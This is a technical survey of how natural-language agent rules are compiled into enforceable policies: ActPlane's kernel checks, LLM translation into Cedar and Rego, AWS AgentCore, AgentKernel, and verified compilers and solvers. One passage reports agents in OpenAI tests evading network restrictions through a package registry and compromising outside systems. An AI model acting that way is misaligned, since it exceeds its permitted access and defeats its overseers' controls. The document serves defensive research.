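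According to Anthropic's guide to managed MCP servers, Claude Code normally merges the company's `allowedMcpServers` list with each user's own. An administrator who sets an empty array to block all MCP servers therefore blocks them only until a user adds an entry. To prevent this, the administrator must also set `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore the users' lists.

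## Rules in natural language compiled for the operating system

Claude Code's permission rules have a fixed syntax, so the program can warn users about some of the rules it can't apply. Developers also give coding agents rules in ordinary English, in files named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that the agent's software passes to the model. A typical rule is "run the tests before committing" (recording a set of changes in the project's history). The model usually follows such rules, but nothing enforces them.

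To enforce the sentence, someone has to turn it into a rule about commands and files. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the distance between the two a "semantic gap". Conventional software bridges this gap with layers. The kernel controls which files a browser may open, and the browser controls which cookies go to which website. An agent turns a request in English directly into tool calls, with no layer in between to apply a rule about, for example, "sensitive data".

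The same paper proposes mutual entailment as the standard for a correct translation, meaning that the prose and the formal policy must agree on every decision in every situation the agent can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because prose is ambiguous. The first section's definition of faithful enforcement took the set of permitted actions as given, but a translator starting from prose has to work out that set first.

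### Instruction files in 64 projects

ActPlane is a research system that turns natural-language instructions into rules for the Linux kernel. Before building it, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what developers write in instruction files for AI agents. On 23 May 2026 they collected 84 files from 64 popular public repositories, giving priority to AI-agent projects, and split them into 2,116 statements. They classed 1,361 of these (64%) as policies, meaning statements that require, forbid or set a condition on something the agent does. The rest described the project.

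They then sorted the policies by what a mechanism would have to observe to enforce them:

| What the mechanism needs | Example | Share of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable, because the policy concerns reasoning or style | Explain your reasoning before making changes | 17% |
| The contents of files | Prefer `const` to `let` in code | 38% |
| One system event | Never push directly to the main branch | 29% |
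| A history of events | Run the full test suite before committing | 16% |

Rules that need a history are the smallest group, but 81% of the repositories had at least one.

Most policies also leave out information that a mechanism would need. Of the 1,127 that a system could observe, only 26.4% are complete, meaning they name all the commands and paths involved. Another 64.2% depend on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depend on the current task, such as whether the user has approved a change. The published shares imply that only about 13% of the 607 policies ActPlane can enforce (the last two rows of the table) are complete. This share is lower because most of the complete policies concern file contents.

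These percentages rest largely on the judgement of language models. A model extracted the statements and labelled them in two passes. A script checked that the extracts covered each file and matched its wording, and Claude and Codex agents cross-checked the results. Human annotators then reviewed 100 statements and confirmed the labels, but the paper gives no rate of disagreement. Some labels are debatable. For example, the rule against pushing to the main branch is labelled as complete and as concerning a single event, but when `git push` is run without a branch name, its effect depends on how the repository is set up.

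### From a sentence to a kernel check

Zheng and colleagues give an ActPlane rule for running tests before committing, based on a project written in the language Go. In words, it stops the agent from running `git commit` unless `go test` has succeeded since the last change to a Go file. Each part of the rule settles something that the English sentence leaves open:

| Part of the rule | What the translator decided |
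|---|---|
| `source AGENT = exec "claude"` | The rule covers Claude Code and the processes it starts, but not the developer's own commits |
| `kill` | The kernel ends a process that breaks the rule |
| `exec "git" "commit"` | Committing means starting the program git with the argument "commit" |
| `unless after exec "go" "test"` | Running the tests means starting `go test` |
| `exits 0` | The tests must pass |
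| `since write "**/*.go"` | A later change to any Go file makes the test run out of date |
| `because` and a message | The agent learns what to do next |

The fourth choice makes the rule more permissive than many developers would want. A command pattern in ActPlane can check only one argument, so running the tests for a single package satisfies the rule. The rule's message to the agent, however, specifies `go test ./...`, which tests the whole project. A developer could fix this by writing a separate program that runs the full suite and naming that program in the rule.

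Without the `since` clause, one successful test run would permit every later commit in the session. Even with the clause, an agent can change a configuration file or test data after a successful run and commit without rerunning the tests, though either change could make them fail. An agent that has only corrected a typo in the documentation must still run the tests once before it can commit. The English sentence does require this, but its author may not have intended it.

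The translator also has to choose what happens when the agent breaks the rule. In ActPlane, `block` refuses the operation before it starts, `kill` acts once it has begun, and `notify` lets it go ahead and informs the agent.

ActPlane enforces its rules with eBPF, an extended form of the BPF language that seccomp uses. It lets a privileged program attach small checks to events throughout the kernel. The test rule might work as follows:

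1. Before the agent starts, ActPlane compiles the rule into a compact table, loads it into the kernel and gives the agent's process the label AGENT.
2. The agent edits a Go file and runs `go test`. When the test process ends, the kernel program reads its exit code. If the code is 0, the condition for committing holds.
3. The agent edits another Go file, and the condition lapses.
4. The agent runs a release script, which starts `git commit`. The git process has inherited the label AGENT through the script, so the kernel ends it.
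5. ActPlane passes the rule's message to the agent.

A mechanism that checked only tool calls would have received the name of the script in step 4, with no mention of a commit.

### Labels that follow data

The label AGENT is a simple case of information-flow control, a technique that tracks where data may have come from. Each process, file and network endpoint has a set of labels. When a process reads a file, ActPlane adds the file's labels to the process's. When a process writes to a file, ActPlane adds the process's labels to the file's. A new process starts with its parent's labels. The kernel stores each set as 64 bits, so combining two sets takes a single operation.

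Suppose a rule forbids sending data from .env, the file of passwords, to the network. Any process that reads .env gets the file's label, and so does any file that process then writes. If a second process reads one of those files and tries to open a connection, the kernel blocks the connection. A Landlock rule could keep the agent from reading .env at all, but it couldn't let the agent read the file while preventing it from sending the data.

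Labels record only that data may have flowed, so a process that has read .env can no longer connect to anything the rule covers, even to send something unrelated. Like Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file, this is a stricter substitute for the intended rule. In a long session the labels pile up until they block ordinary work. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess, which clears the labels it would have inherited, but they don't explain how this fits with their principle that labels pass from parent to child and never disappear. The labels would offer little protection if the restricted agent could decide when to clear them.

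### Who may write rules

ActPlane distinguishes two kinds of rule by when they arrive. Rules loaded before the agent starts have higher authority, whether a person or another model wrote them, and the agent can't change them. While it runs, the agent can add rules for itself and the processes it starts, but it can't remove or weaken the rules it inherited. If *D* is a group of processes with its own rules,

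policy(*D*) = policy(parent of *D*) ∪ local rules of *D*.

New rules can only restrict the agent further, as with additional Landlock layers. A checker inside the kernel also rejects additions that would satisfy an exception in an inherited rule.

The case for letting agents write rules is that they have already read the repository and can find out which command runs the tests. But Zheng and colleagues claim no safety guarantee for rules that an agent writes for itself, since a compromised agent could write none. About 87% of the enforceable policies need knowledge of the project or task, so many of them will be enforced only by the agent's own rules, without a safety guarantee, unless someone works out the details before the agent starts.

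The paper also does not count the compiler among the components that must be correct, on the grounds that a bug there could weaken only the agent's own rules. This is hard to accept because ActPlane also compiles the rules it loads before the agent starts, and a compiler can widen an administrator's rule without anyone noticing, as AppArmor's parser did.

Zheng and colleagues leave rules about file contents to linters, which are programs that check source code. They also exclude side channels, through which a program leaks information indirectly, and attacks on the kernel. ActPlane recognises programs by name, so a different Git client could create a commit without matching a rule about commits, though other rules could still match its file writes and connections.

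### What the experiments measured

A Codex agent using GPT-5.5 translated all 607 enforceable policies into rules that compiled, for about three cents each. Only two needed a second attempt. About two thirds of the resulting clauses used `notify`, so they would inform the agent without stopping it.

A rule that compiles can still be wrong, so Zheng and colleagues also tested the rules in use. They chose 38 policies and had a model generate five records of agent activity for each, two that complied with the policy and three that broke it. They replayed the 190 records under five systems, let the agent continue for a few steps, and had another model judge the outcome.

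| System | Violations resolved, out of 114 | Errors on compliant records, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that approves each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks information flow between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The paper reports that ActPlane resolves 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the other systems. The 3.2 comes from comparing it with its own engine without explanations. Against the three outside systems, the range is 2.0 to 2.3. The version without explanations detected almost as many violations as the full one (75.4% against 77.2%), but its agents seldom changed their approach after a bare refusal. Much of the reported advantage therefore reflects how well the messages guide an agent.

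The test also suits ActPlane. It includes only policies that ActPlane can enforce, and in two thirds of the violations the forbidden action happens inside a script or another file, where checks on tool calls have little information about it. All the systems performed about equally well on violations made directly through a tool call.

ActPlane still wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 compliant records, and overly broad rules caused 17 of these errors. When the translating model revised its rules after seeing the violations they had missed, the detection rate rose to 94.7%. That rate was measured on the same records that prompted the revisions, so it probably overstates how well the new rules would work on other records.

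A second experiment used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace tasks that can't be completed without doing something harmful, such as copying credentials to an outsider. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. Using rules that a model wrote from the task description, ActPlane stopped the harmful action in 78 of these (74%). It missed harmful chat messages, harmful file contents and changes made inside a separate service. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

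In this experiment, the request described the harmful action, so the model that wrote the rules had the information it needed to forbid that action. Hostile instructions that an agent finds on a web page halfway through a task would be harder to guard against, because the rules would have been written before the agent saw the instructions.

ActPlane slows programs only slightly. With 32 rules loaded, it slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown was at most 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements.

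### How accurately models translate prose into policies

ActPlane's tests don't show how often a generated rule exactly matches the meaning of the sentence it came from. Studies of access-control languages come closer to measuring this, particularly studies of Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services. A Cedar policy consists of "permit" and "forbid" rules. A request passes if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. Software can compare two Cedar policies over all possible requests, so researchers can test a translation's meaning instead of its wording.

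Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, asked models to write Cedar policies for 375 scenarios. One of their examples is a rule that lets finance managers make payments in business hours and at no other time. The invoice must also have been approved, but this second condition doesn't apply to a manager on the company's own network. If *M*, *H*, *A* and *N* stand for manager, business hours, approved invoice and company network, the rule permits

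*M* ∧ *H* ∧ (*A* ∨ *N*).

A natural mistake is to write the exception as a separate permit rule, which gives

(*M* ∧ *H* ∧ *A*) ∨ (*M* ∧ *N*).

A manager on the company network can then issue payments at midnight. The exception was meant to lift only the requirement for an approved invoice, but it also lifts the restriction on hours.

Each scenario came with a set of checks, and a policy counted as correct only if it passed them all. A policy is too permissive if it allows anything beyond the "ceiling", and too strict if it denies any request listed in the "floor". A third kind of check requires the policy to permit at least one request of a certain sort.

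In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test on 200 cases. For each case, they generated a reference policy from a structured description, had a model rewrite the description as prose, and gave the prose to the translator. The translator's policy had to permit exactly the same requests as the reference.

*Reparo* (2026) covers both Cedar and Rego. It repairs generated policies using error messages from each language's validator, then compares the policies' individual decisions with the expected ones.

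| Study | Translator | Valid policies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Cedar | GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% of policies |
| Zhou and colleagues, Cedar | Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% of policies |
| Vatsa and colleagues, Cedar | GPT-6-Luna, directly | Not given separately | 66% of policies |
| Vatsa and colleagues, Cedar | GPT-6-Luna, with AutoCedar | Not given separately | 89% of policies |
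| *Reparo*, Cedar | Several models, with repair | 99–100% | 82.0–86.5% of decisions |
| *Reparo*, Rego | Several models, with repair | 99–100% | 76.3–80.2% of decisions |

The rates in the last column aren't directly comparable, because some measure agreement on individual decisions and others measure agreement on whole policies. A policy with one mistake may still get most decisions right, so agreement on decisions tends to be higher. The rates also depend on the prose being translated. Vatsa and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models reproduced 93.7% of policies after a round trip from policy to prose and back, while other models reproduced 45.8%. A description made from a policy presumably mentions most of its conditions, unlike a sentence in a CLAUDE.md file.

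Wherever the table gives a validity rate, nearly all the policies were valid, but many policies or decisions were wrong. Smaller models can also fail to write valid policies. Before training, a small open model that Zhou and colleagues tested wrote valid Cedar for only 45% of the scenarios. After they trained it on about 5,400 verified scenarios, 99% of its policies were valid and 46.9% were correct, a higher share of correct policies than either large model produced.

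Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the checks. AutoCedar, which generated the checks for *RAISE*, sometimes produced wrong checks in its own evaluation. It breaks a document into single conditions, asks a person or a model to approve each one, and calculates the ceilings and floors from them. Another model then writes a policy and corrects it until it passes. In the test with reference policies, 197 of the 200 runs finished and all the resulting policies passed their checks, but 19 differed from the reference. In 16 of these, the floor required the policy to permit something that the reference forbids.

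An early misreading can also pass every later check. In one of the paper's examples, a rule lets the members of a band download its new album. If the translator records "band member" as a role that a user either has or lacks, members of any band can download the album. The resulting policy is valid and matches the approved conditions, so only the reviewer can catch the mistake.

Other systems check for particular mistakes. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a Rego translator that checks whether a phrase such as "their own records" has become a condition in the code. It also tells the model not to write a denial as "allow if not deny", because that would permit a request whenever a missing field left `deny` undefined. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a method that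 turns each rule back into an English sentence, asks a second model whether the original sentence states it, and sends doubtful rules to a person.

A policy's block rate alone can't show whether it translates the written rules faithfully or is far too strict. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated an 88-rule medical policy into Cedar and replayed records of agents working with patient data. In one set of ordinary tasks, the Cedar version blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They present this as a strong result, but a policy that forbade every change would also have blocked all 89. The blocks may well be right, since the medical policy requires confirmation before any change.

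### AgentCore Policy

AWS sells translation from prose to Cedar as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the full release to 3 March. The agent's calls to remote tools go through a gateway, which blocks everything that no policy permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how an administrator's description becomes a policy:

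1. A model drafts Cedar rules from the description.
2. AgentCore builds a list of tools and parameters from the tools' own descriptions, and rejects a draft that refers to anything else.
3. An analysis program looks for rules that permit everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions, and the findings guide corrections.
4. The administrator reviews the candidates and creates policies from them. AgentCore deletes generated candidates after seven days, according to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*.
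5. When the administrator attaches the policies to a gateway, AgentCore analyses them together and refuses the change if they conflict.

Step 3 would catch a rule that requires a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers when the author meant either one. AgentCore can also report that it couldn't translate part of a description (PolicyLayer, *policy_generation_list_assets*), which is safer than guessing.

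But these checks don't compare the policy with the description. Both versions of the payment rule above would pass, since each permits some requests and denies others. A refund limit of $1,000 would also pass if the administrator had written $100. Vatsa and colleagues make the same criticism. AWS reports that the checks make the generated policies significantly more accurate, but gives no error rate. Until it does, the administrator's review in step 4 is the main protection against a plausible misreading.

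An administrator can first run a policy in a mode that only logs its decisions, similar to OpenShell's audit mode. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes Dogwood, a language AWS has since added whose conditions can refer to earlier events in a session. A gateway could then require one tool call to come before another, but it still wouldn't detect a commit inside a script that the agent ran on its own machine.

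### Tool layer, kernel or both

AWS argues for enforcing rules at the tool layer because a model can affect the outside world only through the software that carries out its tool calls. At that layer, a rule can refer to the amount of a refund or the customer's tier. By the time the request reaches the kernel, it is usually encrypted data on its way to a server. Steinder and Franke add that existing operating systems have no way to classify an operation as reversible or irreversible, which matters for an agent that sends emails and moves money (*Towards an Agent Operating System*, 2026).

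This argument works well for tools that each do one narrow thing, but it is much weaker for a shell, because one approved call can start any number of programs. In ActPlane's tests, the three systems that checked tool calls caught almost none of the violations hidden inside other files. ActPlane caught many of them, but it cannot identify an action as a refund.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check at the tool layer that writes rules for the operating system to enforce. Before a tool starts, the check uses the agent's permissions, the tool's declared needs and the trustworthiness of the data behind the request to calculate a list of permitted file paths, network endpoints and name lookups. A privileged program installs the list in the kernel through eBPF, and it applies to every process the tool starts. Because the list includes name lookups, it could have stopped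 the leak through ping in Claude Code.

When several parties set permissions, AgentKernel allows only what they all allow:

*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context).

One careless party therefore can't widen what another has restricted. But the list is itself a translation, which AgentKernel has to make again for each tool call. If the list is too broad, the kernel will enforce it anyway, and if it is too narrow, the tool will fail partway through its work. A list of permitted resources also can't express "run the tests before committing", though AgentKernel later compares the agent's plan with a record of its actions and might detect that the tests were missing. Zou and colleagues argue for their design without measuring it, and they leave formal proofs to later work. The design also depends on the agent having no other route to its tools, such as a stored password.

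Even two layers on the agent's machine can fail to control what happens beyond it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents got around their network restrictions through a shared package registry during internal tests with some of the models' safeguards turned off. The agents were allowed to contact the registry, which could send requests to the internet on their behalf. They went on to compromise systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that permits contact with "only one package registry", like the one in the first section, would not have prevented this unless someone had also restricted what the registry could reach.

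## Proving that a translation keeps a rule's meaning

AgentCore can't check a Cedar policy against the English description it came from, because the description has no exact meaning. But once someone writes the rule in a formal language, engineers can check the later steps exactly. They can prove a compiler correct for all inputs, check each translation separately, or test an implementation against a formal model.

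### Jitk, a compiler with a proof

In *Jitk* (2014), Wang, Lazar and colleagues describe a compiler for seccomp policies with a proof that covers every policy it accepts. They wrote both in Coq, a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof).

A developer writes the policy in SCPL, a small rule language modelled on libseccomp's interface. For example, a policy for the remote-login program OpenSSH returns an error for open, allows harmless calls such as getpid, and kills the process if it makes any call not listed. Jitk processes the policy in three stages, and each has its own proof:

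1. A compiler turns the rules into a BPF filter. The filter makes the same decision as the rules on every input.
2. The program encodes the filter as bytes and passes them to the kernel, which decodes them. Decoding always recovers the original filter.
3. A second compiler turns the filter into machine code. The code returns the same result as the filter.

Together these give the main theorem. If Jitk accepts a policy *p* and produces machine code *n*, then *n*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) for every filter input *x*.

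The proof for the third stage works one instruction at a time. In the formal definition of BPF, the state of a running filter consists of two registers, a small memory and the instructions still to run. For each kind of instruction, the proof shows that if the filter and its translation are in matching states before the instruction runs, they are in matching states afterwards. They therefore still match when the filter returns its decision.

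While writing the proof, Wang and colleagues discovered that they had forgotten to reject division by zero, and they couldn't finish the proof until they fixed this. They also found several jumps that were off by one. A proof based on a correct definition of the comparison would also have exposed libseccomp's faulty "less than", because nobody could have proved the case in which the argument's upper half is the larger one.

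Seccomp filters are unusually easy to verify because they can only jump forward and therefore can't loop. Even so, verifying about 520 lines of compiler code took 2,300 lines of proof.

#### What the theorem assumes

The proof also relies on 420 lines of definitions, which give the meaning of SCPL and BPF. If they define an operation incorrectly, the compiler will implement the incorrect version and the proof will still succeed. Wang and colleagues also assume, without proof, that several other components work:

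- Coq's proof checker, and the tools that turn the Coq code into a program that runs
- about 70 lines of code for input and output
- the assembler that produces the final machine code
- the rest of the kernel, which has to give the filter the right input and act on its answer

The theorem covers only policies that Jitk accepts. NetBSD's kernel once rejected every filter that used multiplication. Jitk could have the same fault and still satisfy the theorem, and even a version that rejected every policy would satisfy it. When Jitk rejects a filter, the kernel returns an error to the program that submitted it. If the program ignores the error, it runs without a filter.

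#### Later work

Jitk was a prototype. It couldn't produce code for 64-bit PCs, and it ran the compiler as a separate program outside the kernel, which added about 20 milliseconds to an OpenSSH login. In 2020 Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues, including Wang, built Jitterbug, a framework for verifying the BPF compilers inside the Linux kernel. *Specification and verification in the field* reports that they used it to build a verified compiler for 32-bit RISC-V processors and to fix 16 previously unknown bugs in five compilers already in use. Jitterbug covers the step from BPF to machine code, but not the earlier step from rules to BPF, where libseccomp's fault occurred.

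### Checking one translation with a solver

Proving a compiler correct takes specialist work, and each change to the compiler can require more. It is often easier to leave the compiler unproved and check each rule it produces by searching for an action on which the original and compiled rules give different results.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can prove that a translation keeps a rule's meaning. Given a formula about numbers, text or sets, it tries to find values that make the formula true or to prove that none exist. The OpenShell prover uses an SMT solver called Z3.

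Suppose the specification lets the agent write only in /project/out, and a translator implements this by checking whether a path starts with the text "/project/out", without a final slash. Let *p* be the file's full path after the kernel has followed any links.

- The specification *S*(*p*) holds if *p* begins with "/project/out/".
- The compiled rule *P*(*p*) holds if *p* begins with "/project/out".

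There are two questions for the solver:

| Question | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the compiled rule too strict? | *S*(*p*) ∧ ¬*P*(*p*) | No solution |
| Is the compiled rule too permissive? | *P*(*p*) ∧ ¬*S*(*p*) | A path such as /project/outside/x |

The first formula has no solution because any text that begins with the longer prefix also begins with the shorter one. The second has many solutions. One is /project/out, the directory itself, which the specification's author may not have considered. The author has to decide whether the agent should be able to rename or delete that directory, and can then exclude this path from the query to see the other solutions. Another solution, /project/outside/x, is clearly the result of a mistake in the translation.

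When the translator adds the slash, neither formula has a solution. This result covers every possible path, whereas a test suite could try only some.

In this small example, the corrected rule is identical to the specification. A real compiler's output can look very different from its source. AppArmor's parser, for example, turns rules into automata. If someone had written formulas for AppArmor's mount rules and its automata, a solver could have compared the make-slave rule with the parser's output and returned an ordinary mount of proc as a case where the two differ.

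The result applies only to the translation that the solver checked, so a new version of the rule needs a new check. Each check is reliable only if the two formulas represent the rules accurately and the solver works properly, but it doesn't require the compiler to be correct in general.

### Zelkova

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses solvers in this way on a very large scale. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018), Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, a tool that converts AWS access policies into formulas. An AWS policy's allow and deny statements combine in the same way as Cedar's permit and forbid rules. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on stand for the allow statements and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on for the deny statements, the formula is

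(*A*₁ ∨ *A*₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(*D*₁ ∨ *D*₂ ∨ …).

Zelkova's basic operation is to check whether a policy *X* is at most as permissive as a policy *Y*. This is true if *X* ⇒ *Y* holds for every request, which means the solver can't find a request that *X* allows and *Y* blocks.

In one of the paper's examples, policy *X* lets students in a university course read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy *Y* lets everyone read everything in the course's folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova confirms that *Y* allows everything *X* allows, but *Y* also allows much more. Under *Y*, people outside the university can read the answers, because the exception covers only students.

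A security team can write a requirement as a policy and use it as an upper bound on what other policies allow. For example, it could write a policy that lets people read course files only from the university's private network and allows all unrelated actions. Any policy that is no more permissive than this one meets the requirement. The team doesn't need to learn a separate language for stating requirements.

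The solver also checks requests with missing fields, which test writers often forget. One AWS condition requires every value of a field to be on a list. If the field is missing, there are no values to check and the condition holds, much as `every` holds for an empty list in Rego. Backes and colleagues show a message queue whose policy appears to accept messages from only one source. Because the policy uses this condition, anyone can send a message by leaving the source out of the request. Zelkova correctly reports that the queue is open to everyone.

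The formulas have to be written carefully. The pattern `ab*bc` matches "ab", followed by any text, followed by "bc". A formula that only checks whether text begins with "ab" and ends with "bc" would also accept "abc", where the two parts overlap. Zelkova's formula therefore has to exclude "abc" explicitly.

In 2018 Zelkova answered 99% of questions within 160 milliseconds. It could return "unknown" if the solver ran out of time or the policy used an unsupported feature. Anyone who builds a deployment check on such a tool has to decide how to handle "unknown", and accepting the policy would be another way to fail open.

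#### Several policies at once

AWS's decision on a request often depends on more than one policy, and evaluating each policy separately and then combining the results can give the wrong answer. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a role called Ace in one customer's account and a storage bucket in another's. AWS allows Ace's request to use the bucket because the bucket's policy grants access to Ace's account as a whole and a policy in that account extends that access to Ace.

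Zelkova would find that Ace's policy allows the request but the bucket's policy doesn't, because the bucket's policy names the account, not Ace. An analyst who required both policies to allow the request would wrongly conclude that AWS blocks it. The newer tool evaluates the bucket's policy twice, once for Ace and once for the account, because in AWS the account can pass its access to Ace.

### Cedar's analysis tools

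AWS's older policy language was already in use when engineers built Zelkova, so they had to find formulas for whatever it contained. Cedar, by contrast, was designed together with its analysis. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues explain in *Cedar* (2024) that they balanced the design to give policies a "sound and complete logical encoding". Soundness means that if the analysis reports that a property holds, it holds for every request. Completeness means that a real request can cause any violation the analysis reports. Zelkova's encoding is sound but not complete.

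In June 2025 AWS released the analysis tools as open source. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows how they compare an old policy with a new one. In a photo-sharing application, users may view their own photos and any image that isn't private. If *O* means that the user owns the photo, *I* that the file is an image and *V* that it is private, the rule is

*O* ∨ (*I* ∧ ¬*V*).

A developer rewrites this as three simpler rules. One permits owners, another permits access to images, and a third forbids access to private files. Because a forbid rule in Cedar overrides every permit rule, the result is

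(*O* ∨ *I*) ∧ ¬*V*.

The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, because owners can no longer view their own private photos. If the developer moves the privacy condition into the rule for images, the tool confirms that the old and new versions are equivalent.

The analysis tools themselves translate Cedar into logic, so they could contain the same kinds of mistakes as any other compiler. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, describes how AWS proved the tools correct in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The proofs caught subtle bugs in the code that simplifies formulas and handles errors.

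Solvers can also return impossible answers. Cedar lets categories contain other categories, and a solver may return a category that contains itself. SymCert repairs such answers so that each reported difference is a request that could occur.

The framework has about 2,200 lines of code and 21,700 lines of proof. Writing the code took roughly 160 hours, and proving it correct took roughly 500. It then took one working day to write and prove five analyses, including checks of whether two policies are equivalent and whether one allows everything the other does. AWS applied a demonstration tool to eight published example applications and found possible mistakes in three. The guarantee still depends on the solver, which SymCert assumes to be correct.

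### Testing Cedar against its model

AWS proved these results about a version of Cedar written in Lean, but applications use a version written in Rust, which is better suited to production software. According to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), AWS didn't prove the Rust code correct directly because the tools for doing so couldn't yet handle enough of the language, and didn't deploy code generated from Lean because that would have made Cedar harder to debug and maintain.

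Instead, they wrote a short model in Lean and proved properties of it. The model covers the parts of Cedar that evaluate policies, decide requests and validate policies before use. It has 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 in the Rust version, which also includes parsers and optimisations. The proved properties include these:

- If any forbid rule applies, Cedar denies the request.
- If no permit rule applies, Cedar denies the request.
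- The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.
- If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating it never causes a type error, such as a comparison between a user and a number.

Cedar's developers use differential testing to check that the Rust code matches the model. A program generates random policies, data and requests, gives them to both the model and the code, and compares the answers. Each test runs for six hours a day, and most try millions of inputs. For parts without a model, such as the parser, the developers test general properties of the Rust code. For example, if Cedar prints a policy as text and reads it back, the policy should not change.

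| Method | Bugs found | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Lean model | 4 | The validator |
| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 | 6 in evaluating and deciding requests, 4 in the validator |
| Testing properties of the Rust code | 11 | 6 in the parser and printer, 2 in the formatter, 3 in the validator |

A disagreement doesn't show which version is wrong. In one case, the Rust code wrongly accepted internet addresses with numbers in octal (base 8), which the model rejected. In another, the model rejected a valid way of writing an address. An early release of Cedar could measure the length of text, but the Rust code and the model counted different units, such as bytes and characters. Both choices were reasonable, so the developers removed the feature.

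Random testing is weaker than proof because it depends on the inputs the generator produces. Disselkoen and colleagues found that about a third of the conditions from one generator were just "true" or "false", which tested very little, so they added a better generator. They also list nine bugs that the tests missed. One was in the Rust code for the `in` operator, which Cedar uses to decide whether, for example, a user belongs to a group. Another made the validator run forever on certain policies, which the tests were very unlikely to produce. Lean requires a proof that every function finishes, and the developers found this bug while writing that proof.

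AWS now tests its analysis tools the same way. Torlak reports that a Rust version runs in production and that AWS compares it with the Lean version every day.

Barnett and colleagues used a similar method for their model of AWS's authorization engine, but instead of random tests they used about 1,500 that systematically covered the possible combinations of policy types and results. They compared the model, the engine and a third program that followed AWS's public documentation. The model and the engine agreed on every test. The third program differed in two unusual cases, and AWS corrected the documentation. The tests didn't vary the wording of individual policies, because the model relies on Zelkova for those.

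### What a correct proof can miss

#### Facts outside the model

Jitk's theorem covers only the data a seccomp filter receives. That data doesn't include file paths, so a developer can't express "write only in /project/out" in SCPL. The developer would have to write a broader rule, such as one that allows openat, and Jitk would guarantee that the kernel enforced that rule.

A solver can detect this problem if the formulas include the observation *o* from the first section. The query asks for two actions *a* and *b* such that

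*S*(*a*) ∧ ¬*S*(*b*) ∧ *o*(*a*) = *o*(*b*).

For seccomp, the solver could return the two writes from the first section, one to report.txt and one to main.py. If the solver finds any solution, the translator needs a different mechanism.

This works only if the model includes the behaviour that matters. Suppose the mechanism compares the path as the agent typed it, and both formulas also treat the path as plain text. The path /project/out/../src/main.py begins with the right prefix, so the solver finds no difference between the rules, although the write would change the source code. Similarly, io_uring requests bypass a seccomp filter even if the filter translates the policy perfectly.

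#### Mistakes in the specification

A proof that two rules are equivalent can't show that either is the rule its author wanted. Gatekeeper's registry template compares prefixes, as its documentation states, so a solver would find no difference between the code and the documented behaviour. An administrator who left the slash off the end of a registry prefix would still permit the wrong registries.

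Cedar's theorem about forbid rules covers only rules that apply to the request. If a rule refers to a field that doesn't exist, evaluating it causes an error, and Cedar ignores the rule. A forbid rule that misspells `resource.owner` as `resource.pwner` might therefore forbid nothing, like the Rego deny rules with wrong field names. The validator catches this if the developer has supplied a schema, which lists the fields that exist. Cedar's public analysis library can also check that a policy never causes an error, according to Rust Digger's *cedar-policy-symcc*.

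It helps to state the intention a second time in a different form, such as an upper bound for Zelkova, and compare the two. Another approach is to show people what a policy permits. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes a method that reduces a complex policy to a short list of statements about who has access. AWS uses this method in its IAM Access Analyzer service. If the list for the course folder included "everyone", the university's administrator would probably notice. Both approaches could also help with rules that a language model has drafted.

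#### Confidentiality

In the cases so far, a stricter translation might block useful work, but it couldn't permit anything the specification forbids. A stricter translation of a confidentiality rule, however, can violate the specification.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret does only things the original could do, but it violates the policy because it reveals the secret every time.

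| Secret bit | Possible outputs of the original system | Possible outputs of the narrower system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

This is because the policy applies to the whole set of possible runs, whereas an ordinary rule, such as "send nothing after reading a file", applies to each run separately. Let *T* be the set of runs that a system can produce, and *R* the set that the rule allows. The system satisfies the rule if *T* ⊆ *R*. If a translation removes some runs from *T*, the remaining set *T′* satisfies *T′* ⊆ *T* ⊆ *R*, so the rule still holds.

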